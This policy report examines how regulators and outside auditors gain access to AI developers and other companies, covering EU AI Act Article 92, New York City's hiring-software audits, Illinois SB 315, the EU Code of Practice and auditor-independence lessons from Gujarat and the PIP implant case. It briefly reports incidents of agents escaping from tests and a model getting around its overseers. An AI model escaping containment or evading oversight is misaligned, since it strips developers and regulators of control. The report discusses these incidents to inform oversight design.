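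Even a favourable ruling on scope might come too late. OpenAI told its investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to demand weights, presumably including encrypted ones and the means to read them, but the Commission can't demand weights that a company has deleted. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut a model down and is using a different one. He thinks the more important question is which powers can prevent the next incident.

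### A developer with no EU office

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so it covers the imagined developer even though the developer has no staff or servers in Europe. The AI Office's remit therefore includes American and Chinese companies, and McNeil mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek. Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, and Article 92 requires the developer "or its representative" to supply what the Commission requests.

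The Commission can send its decision to the representative, who is unlikely to hold the model. If the developer refuses to hand over the weights, the Commission can't send an inspector to collect them from a data centre in Texas, but it can impose a fine or restrict the model's sale in the EU. A company with millions of European customers has a strong reason to comply, but one with few might prefer to leave the market. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to expressly exclude use in the EU in their contracts.

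In practice, the Commission's access depends on whether the developer wants to do business in Europe. This works well for risks from using the product, since a chatbot that nobody in Europe can use is unlikely to give a European novice instructions for making a pathogen. It doesn't help much with a model that could reach European computers without having any European customers, such as an agent that escapes from a test.

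DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so the AI Office can study their internals without asking the company. It would still need DeepSeek's cooperation to see the training data, earlier versions or internal test results.

### Does this count as third-party access?

A regulator that acts for consumers is a second party in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, so an evaluation by the AI Office's own staff is not a third-party evaluation. Appointed experts are harder to classify because they come from outside both the developer and the Commission and must be independent of the industry, but work on the Commission's behalf.

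| | Invited evaluation | Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Developer or evaluator, if both agree | A researcher who meets the conditions | The Commission |
| Who decides the access | Both sides, by contract | A national regulator | The Commission |
| What it can reach | Whatever the contract lists | A platform's data | The model, including weights and code |
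| Who controls publication | Depends on the contract | The researcher, who must commit to publishing | Mainly the Commission, since experts have to protect confidential information |
| Use so far | Several published evaluations | No access by mid-September 2026 | No publicly reported evaluation by early December 2026 |

There is a good case for counting experts appointed under Article 92 as third parties. The main weakness of invited evaluation is that the developer can withhold access or stop inviting a critic. Under Article 92, the Commission orders the access, and the developer can remove an expert only by persuading the Commission. An expert could therefore report that the model helps novices with a pathogen and still get the next appointment.

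But the Commission, rather than the expert, chooses the model, the question and the level of access, and nobody outside it can require an evaluation. Researchers who suspect that the imagined developer's claim is false can file a complaint through the AI Office's complaint tool, which is open to any person or organisation, as 高 explains. An employee with evidence can use a separate whistleblower tool. The Scientific Panel has more influence because a qualified alert is one of the triggers in Article 92, but the AI Office still decides whether to act on it. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

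The other difficulty is that neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. Confidentiality is easier to justify here than in a private contract, because the experts may have held the model's weights. But outside researchers can't check unpublished findings, and Cotra's argument against relying on evaluators' private judgement also applies to the Commission's experts.

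Article 92 is therefore better described as access for a public authority, which third parties may help to carry out. The state has good reasons to keep the strongest form of access to itself. If any university could demand a frontier model's weights, thieves could steal them from many more places, and the developer would face many more requests. A compromise would let outsiders demand an evaluation without receiving the model. For example, the AI Office might have to publish its reasons whenever it declined to act on a qualified alert.

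Without such a duty, access depends on the Commission's priorities, which include more than safety. McNeil notes that the EU's recent fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and that the EU relies heavily on American software. If the Commission delays an evaluation for reasons like these, a researcher who thinks the pathogen claim is false can file another complaint.

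## Audits that the law obliges a company to commission

In a mandated private audit, the law obliges a company to hire an outside auditor, usually once a year and at its own expense, and to publish at least part of what the auditor finds. The audit doesn't depend on a regulator's priorities, whereas the European Commission may examine a frontier model if it has grounds to, but doesn't have to.

Lawmakers who require audits have to decide which companies the law covers, what the auditor examines, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. Since 2023, New York City has required audits of software that helps employers choose staff. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and a bill in New York State would do the same. The table also includes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of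 Practice, which calls for outside tests of models rather than audits of companies.

| | Who must commission it | What the outsider examines | What the outsider may see | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies whose software weighs heavily in hiring or promotion | How often the software selects people of each sex and race | Left open | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website |
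| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large | Compliance with the Act | All relevant data and premises | Regulators in full, the public without confidential parts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | All "reasonably necessary" materials | State officials and the public, both with the developer's redactions |
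| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The model itself | "Appropriate" access | The AI Office |
| New York State, A11636 (a bill) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | "Reasonably necessary" materials, at a level the state would set | State officials in full on request, the public in summary |

### Hiring software in New York City

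New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool, such as a program that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people in each of the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. Selection can mean moving someone to the next stage as well as hiring them.

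The auditor then compares the categories. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* gives the formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

Suppose a tool sends 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women on to an interview. The women's impact ratio is

(90 ÷ 200) ÷ (120 ÷ 200) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

and the men's is 1. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations such as Hispanic women, since a tool could treat women and Hispanic applicants fairly on average and still reject most people who are both.

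A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law. The tool in the example is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, as long as it published the figure. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the numbers are small. If the tool picks only 12 of the 200 men and 9 of the 200 women, the women's ratio is again 0.75, but picking one more woman raises it to 0.83. The city's rule therefore lets the audit leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. With 5,000 applicants, the audit could leave out a group of 99 people.

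The rules specify little about access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. The auditor can still do the calculation without that access if it has the tool's outputs and enough applicants, as in the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues. But those outputs can't show the auditor why a tool passes fewer women.

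### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes what 155 Cornell University students found when they searched employers' websites and job listings for the documents that the law requires. The students searched in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, posing as job seekers and spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had collected and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

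Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The counts were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

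The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could have missed notices that employers may lawfully send to candidates later by email or post. This second limitation doesn't apply to the audit count, because employers must publish the audit summary on their websites.

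Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 18 reports were below 0.8, but Wright and colleagues doubt that this result is representative of hiring software. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

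An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants and the EEOC evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine of at most $1,500 a day. The law offers no safe harbour to employers who publish. It also sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a good one does not certify that an employer complies.

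Employers used the 2 per cent exemption to leave out a fifth of all impact ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. That may be statistically sensible in a single audit, but it means readers learn even less about the smallest groups, whose members these employers hire least.

#### Why silence proves nothing

The law applies only to some uses of hiring software, so the low count of audits doesn't show that most employers were breaking it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Suppose two banks lease the same program to score CVs. One gives the score more weight than anything else, and the other gives equal weight to the score and an interview. Only the first needs an audit. An applicant to either bank sees the same web page and can't find out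 how much the score counted.

An employer may post nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, or because it has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its use falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, or posted it where a student searching for half an hour wouldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they don't know how many the law covers.

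Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Most may well be right, but the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view. Another company said that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. If other employers did the same, the law may have changed behaviour in a way that the number of audits doesn't reflect.

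Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both banks would then need an audit. Every employer would also have to send its audit to a single public repository in a standard format. The wider definition would cost employers more, including some whose tools barely affect who gets the job, but a missing audit would then be evidence that an employer had broken the law.

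#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has ruled on. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise.

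Both reviews of the 32 companies began with lists of employers that had already published something, so they could identify poor audits but not employers that owed an audit and had posted nothing. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer concerned.

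DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But DCWP mostly waits for complaints and receives few because the hotline sends them elsewhere, so it would see little non-compliance however much there was. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP had rarely used it.

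Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The agency promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical help from the city. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals leave the hardest part of the problem unaddressed, which is the employers nobody has complained about.

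### Online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit of each very large platform or search engine at least once a year, at the provider's expense. The European Commission designates these services by name, so it is clear who is covered, and anyone can check whether a designated service has published its audit. ChatGPT's search function will also need an audit.

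The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks of its service and handling complaints. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full report, while the public version may leave out confidential information. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares these audits with those Illinois has introduced, because both require a company to have outsiders check what it reports about itself.

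In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found breaches of some duties. But they reached no conclusion on some of the most disputed duties because the Commission was already investigating the same conduct. Although the platforms had paid for independent audits, readers had to wait for the regulator's findings on those duties.

### Illinois and the largest AI developers

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, makes Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026. The governor signed it in early July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits begin a year later.

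#### Who needs an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to have an annual audit. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations include later fine-tuning. The revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large technology company can't avoid the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

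A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue is exempt, however dangerous its model. So is a company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power. The revenue threshold spares small developers the cost of an audit, but the harm an attacker could do with a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. If a developer crosses the threshold later, its duty starts 90 days after it first qualifies.

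A developer has less room than a New York employer to decide that the law doesn't apply, because revenue and computing power are quantities, whereas the weight of a score in a hiring decision depends on how the employer describes it. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can check the list for missing names, but outsiders may not know how much computing power went into a model, since companies often keep that secret.

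#### What the auditor examines

The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", and Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The text is narrower than either description. The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers:

- the developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether the developer follows it
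- the transparency reports that accompany new models
- summaries sent to the state of the risks from models used in-house
- the rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- the limits on what the developer may redact

The audit's stated scope does not include the duty to report safety incidents (Section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20). If a developer failed to report that its agents had escaped from a test and injured someone, the auditor might discover this while reviewing the company's controls but wouldn't have to look for it. Developers may comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if it requires a broader audit than Illinois does, covering incident reporting as well as risk assessments.

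The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have been given real authority. The report must also explain the audit's methods, describe the information reviewed, and name everyone who worked on it. The lead auditor signs the report.

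#### What the auditor may see

The law gives the auditor a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to compare the company's public and private risk reports, but from 2028 an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to make that kind of comparison. The auditor could then check whether any discrepancy, such as the one METR found in Anthropic's account of research acceleration, breaks the rule on misleading statements.

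For security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and keep material confidential, and it may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions are reasonable when the auditor is reading about a model's safeguards. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare a test result from March with meeting minutes from July, and the law doesn't expressly stop the developer from applying the precautions more strictly than the material warrants.

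The law mentions materials but not interviews or queries to a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to judge whether the company follows its framework, especially since the report has to assess whether senior staff have real authority, and documents alone may not show that. A developer could answer that neither a conversation nor a working model is a "material". An auditor would be safer settling this in the contract before starting.

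#### Who reads the report

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Law firms differ in how they describe the copy that goes to the state. Cooley writes that the developer provides "the audit report" to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) specifies a redacted copy, and DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

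The statute supports the last two firms. It requires the developer to send the state "a copy of the redacted report". If the agency or the Attorney General later asks for access, they again get the report "with redactions". A different section exempts "any unredacted version" that state officials possess from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't oblige the developer to give them one. The Attorney General might still get the full report during a lawsuit if a court ordered the developer to produce it.

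The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. If the auditor found that the developer had skipped a promised test on pathogens before releasing a model, the developer could reasonably redact the details of the test. Redacting the finding itself just because it was embarrassing would be unlawful, but officials reading the redacted version might not be able to tell whether a redaction was lawful.

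The auditor can't check that year whether the redactions are justified, because the developer makes them after the audit has ended. But Section 10 also covers redactions, so the next year's auditor could check the earlier ones. This is possible because the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

### Following the framework and being safe

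An Illinois audit compares a developer's conduct partly with rules that the developer wrote. In the earlier example, novices working alone got 9 of 40 laboratory steps right. Suppose the company's framework forbids releasing a model that helps them get 30 right, and a new model helps them get 25. The auditor could correctly report that the company had run its test, applied its threshold and complied. A biosecurity expert might think the threshold far too high, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge that. It calls for recommendations on how to ensure compliance with the law, not on how much danger is acceptable.

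The arrangement also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer can face a penalty under the Act for breaking its own framework. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to give outside testers a helpful-only model for 20 business days than a promise of outside testing "as appropriate". The framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but no clause sets how much it must use them. Latham & Watkins call the same wording in the California and New York laws a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate.

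The timing also limits what an annual audit can prevent. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor reports in December, customers will have used the model for ten months. Vietnam, according to Cooley, instead requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and again after significant changes. That law regulates particular uses of AI, so it isn't a direct template for regulating a developer whose general-purpose system has thousands of uses.

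Compliance audits are still worth having. Many failures at AI companies could be failures to keep their own commitments, such as testing the version they release, and an auditor can check this without resolving scientific disagreements about dangerous capabilities. The Illinois law also requires frameworks to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. European lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers such models. An Illinois auditor could ask a developer how it had applied its framework to an unreleased research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

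#### Auditing without a standard

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the mandate in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (Bos, 2026), arguing that it would force companies to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Bos said nobody had developed any for frontier AI safety. She asked legislators to drop the audit or first commission a study of whether qualified auditors and suitable standards could exist in time.

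Part of Bos's objection concerns two provisions that are not in the bill as passed, a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of harm to children based on emotional distress. The lack of standards is a more serious problem, because two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as a "material" deviation or substantial compliance, and a company might look for the more lenient one.

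The gap is smaller for compliance than for model testing, however. An auditor doesn't need an agreed science of AI risk to check whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests described in it and told the truth about the results. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. The law has no exemption for a developer that can't find an auditor, and the firm advises developers to start looking before 2028.

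### Outside tests under the EU Code of Practice

Illinois does not require outside tests of models, but the EU's Code of Practice does for developers that sign its safety chapter. They agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer that commissioned outside tests of a model's hacking skills would still need outside tests of what the model can do with pathogens. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

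The Code has two exemptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer", with regard to the risk in question, than a model that has already gone through the full assessment.
2. The developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

The first exemption saves outside evaluators from repeating their work on every small update. If a new version does no better than its predecessor on pathogen benchmarks, has no important new abilities and creates no new ways to cause harm, the earlier tests probably still apply. But the developer initially makes this comparison, partly from benchmark scores. If refusal training causes the benchmarks to miss an ability, the model could qualify for the exemption when outside testing matters most.

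The second exemption addresses the kind of worry that Bos raised in Illinois. A shortage of evaluators doesn't put the developer in breach, but the developer has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The weakness is that a developer influences how hard evaluators are to find. A public call might attract nobody if it offers a week's access and little money, and gives the developer a broad right to block publication. The developer's report to the AI Office has to justify the use of an exemption, and the Office can then ask what terms the developer offered. If the developer reports that every qualified group turned down the same contract, the Office would have good reason to ask to see it.

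Neither regime fully replaces the other. The Code's evaluators might find that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen but never see the minutes of the release decision, which the Illinois auditor might read without ever testing the model. A developer covered by both could have to arrange both kinds of work. It would make sense to let the auditor read the evaluators' findings, and the auditor would have a claim to them if they were reasonably necessary for judging compliance with the framework.

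### The audits that California and New York dropped

Before Illinois, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required audits of AI developers and given the state a stronger right than Illinois adopted. According to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, the Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request. Developers would also have had to keep that report for as long as the model was available plus five years, a term that Illinois almost repeated. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

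A draft of SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, which legislators took out before passing the bill in June 2025. Large developers in both states must publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can act against a developer that departs from its own framework, but no independent auditor has to check whether it has. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois audit requirement as the most significant difference between the three laws.

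#### What A11636 would restore

A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July would put an annual outside check back into New York's law. Bill A11636 went to the Assembly's committee on science and technology the same day. It would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier", who would report on four matters:

- whether the developer had complied with its own framework, including every instance where it had not
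- where the framework needed to be clearer or more detailed
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements to the public and to government about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings

The second item addresses developers' incentive to write vague rules. If a framework promised outside testing only "as appropriate", the verifier could not easily find a breach but could report that the phrase was too vague to check. The developer would not have to change the phrase, but officials and customers would have an outsider's criticism of the framework itself. The Illinois law doesn't expressly require such criticism.

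The bill would also give the state more access to the report than Illinois does. The office that administers the law and the Attorney General could inspect an unredacted copy on request, though the report would be exempt from public-records requests. The public would get only a summary, whereas Illinois will publish a redacted copy of the whole report. The verifier would publish the summary and the developer would have to link to it, so the developer could not present a critical report to the public in its own reassuring words, as long as the verifier's summary was frank. The bill would bar verifiers from including anything that endangered the developer's trade secrets or public safety.

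Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with no financial stake in them, and from then on they would need one accredited by the state. The office would have to review its rules every year to keep up with the market for verifiers and the science of catastrophic risk. That partly answers Bos's objection that Illinois requires audits without a plan for developing the standards.

Like the Illinois law, A11636 doesn't expressly require anyone to test a model. But it would direct the state office to decide, by July 2028, what level of access a verifier needs for a "meaningful assessment". If a company promised in its framework that its model would refuse to help with pathogens even when users tried to jailbreak it, the office could reasonably conclude that the verifier should be allowed to attempt jailbreaks.

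## Who chooses, pays and licenses the evaluator

An evaluator can have plenty of access to a developer's information but little independence from the developer. An Illinois auditor, for example, will be able to read a frontier developer's private risk reports, but the developer hires and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose a developer asks a consultancy whether its new model gives novices real help with a pathogen. The consultants get the weights, a helpful-only version, the developer's test results and interviews with anyone they ask for. As in the earlier example, novices complete 9 of 40 laboratory steps correctly without the model and 13 with it. The consultants could report either "a small increase" or "no meaningful increase" without lying.

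The developer chose this consultancy over two others that had published harsher reports on the developer's rivals. The developer pays the fee and will decide in the spring who does the next evaluation. The lead consultant worked for the developer until eight months ago and would like to go back. Under the contract, the developer approves the report before anyone else reads it. The consultants have all the evidence they need, but they have several reasons to prefer the second phrase.

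An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it and on what terms, what ties its staff have to the developer, whether it needs the developer's goodwill for future access, and who controls publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but its investigators acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies had affected their drafting. A journalist with an ordinary account may be independent in all five respects but have very little access.

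In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer controls the terms of an outside evaluation no matter how it begins. They also worry that embedded assessment will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Changing who selects and pays an auditor can make a large difference, according to a field experiment in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

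The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
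3. Independent technical staff revisited some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

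The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could already close a plant for a serious violation, so owners had reason to fear an accurate reading.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned to than at those that had hired them. Lack of skill therefore can't explain most of the false reports. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat checks or the method of payment.

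### What carries over to AI

AI developers could also pay a levy into a central pool, from which a public body would pay evaluators at rates that didn't depend on their findings. Random assignment is harder because there are so few evaluators. If only three groups can assess a model's ability to help with pathogens, the developer will soon know all of them. But it still couldn't pick the most lenient one, and an evaluator wouldn't lose its next assignment by being critical, provided the law also guaranteed access.

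The repeat checks depended on an agreed measuring instrument, which AI lacks. Two technicians who sample the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests an error or a lie. Two honest AI evaluators might word their prompts differently, recruit different novices, and disagree about how much the model helps. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

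Paying for accuracy would therefore be risky. A regulator would have no true reading to compare against, so it might reward evaluators for agreeing with one another, which would discourage anyone from reporting an unusual result. Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions. A second evaluator could score the same transcripts by the same rules, or confirm that the company had tested the version it released. In the example, a second team could check the count of 13 steps, even if it couldn't settle whether four extra steps are "meaningful".

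### The breast implants that nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, filled many of them with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. EU law required the manufacturer to have a private certifier, known as a notified body, assess its design and quality controls. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland for this.

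TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never examined PIP's business records, which could have revealed purchases of industrial silicone, and never had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations under the medical devices directive. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients.

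The directive allowed unannounced visits, so TÜV Rheinland had a right of access that it didn't use. A certifier that depends on manufacturers for its business has little reason to annoy them by arriving without warning, although the case doesn't prove this was TÜV Rheinland's motive. PIP also deceived the certifier, and a publicly funded inspector who announced every visit might have missed the fraud too. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

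An AI developer that knew when evaluators were coming could prepare a more cautious version of its model or tell staff what not to mention. An embedded assessment makes this harder because the evaluators are already inside the company.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition places more trust in auditors' concern for their reputation. It points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that turned out to be a fraud. The prospect of ruin gives auditors a strong incentive to be careful, but Andersen still didn't stop Enron in time. That incentive may also be weaker in AI, where a mistaken finding about a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for years.

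### Licensing the evaluators

Several US measures are meant to make evaluators independent by licensing or registering them. Most use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body, licensed or recognised by government, that checks AI developers.

| | Who licenses | Who selects | Who pays | What a developer gains by passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 (law) | The state's Government Operations Agency | The company that wants an audit | Usually that company, at market rates | An audit that a court may consider as evidence |
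| California, AB 1405 (law) | The same agency, which keeps a register | The company under audit | Usually the company under audit | Nothing specified |
| Virginia, HB 797 and SB 384 (law) | Nobody, since the law only orders a study | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The Department of Commerce | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The bill implies the developer | It meets a legal duty and avoids a referral for an emergency order |

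Developers also choose their evaluators in every scheme in the table that has decided who makes the choice. The schemes use rules on contracts, staff and reporting to address the conflict of interest, and none uses Gujarat's random assignment or central pool.

#### California

Governor Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria for recognising IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and remains free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result.

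Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary in California, where the law expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or running an AI system. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers.

AB 1405 sets rules for people who carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 2029 they must register before offering or conducting one. Someone who only measures what a model can do may fall outside the definition. AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work, such as a safeguard they designed for the client, and requires them to report any material gaps in the access or evidence they had (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

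AB 1405 would deal with part of the conflict in the opening example. If the lead consultant had been materially involved in the developer's pathogen tests eight months earlier, she couldn't take part in the audit, because the law requires a 12-month gap. She also couldn't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but she could start negotiating the day after it ended. Legislators dropped a rule in an earlier version that would have made her wait a year.

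The developer could still choose and pay a friendly auditor. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the developer a report but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Certified accountants can satisfy most of the independence rules by following their profession's standards. That avoids duplication, but those standards don't cover how to interpret a pathogen test.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create rules specific to California while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses that objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and reuse other audits where practicable, but companies may still face different rules in different states.

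#### Virginia

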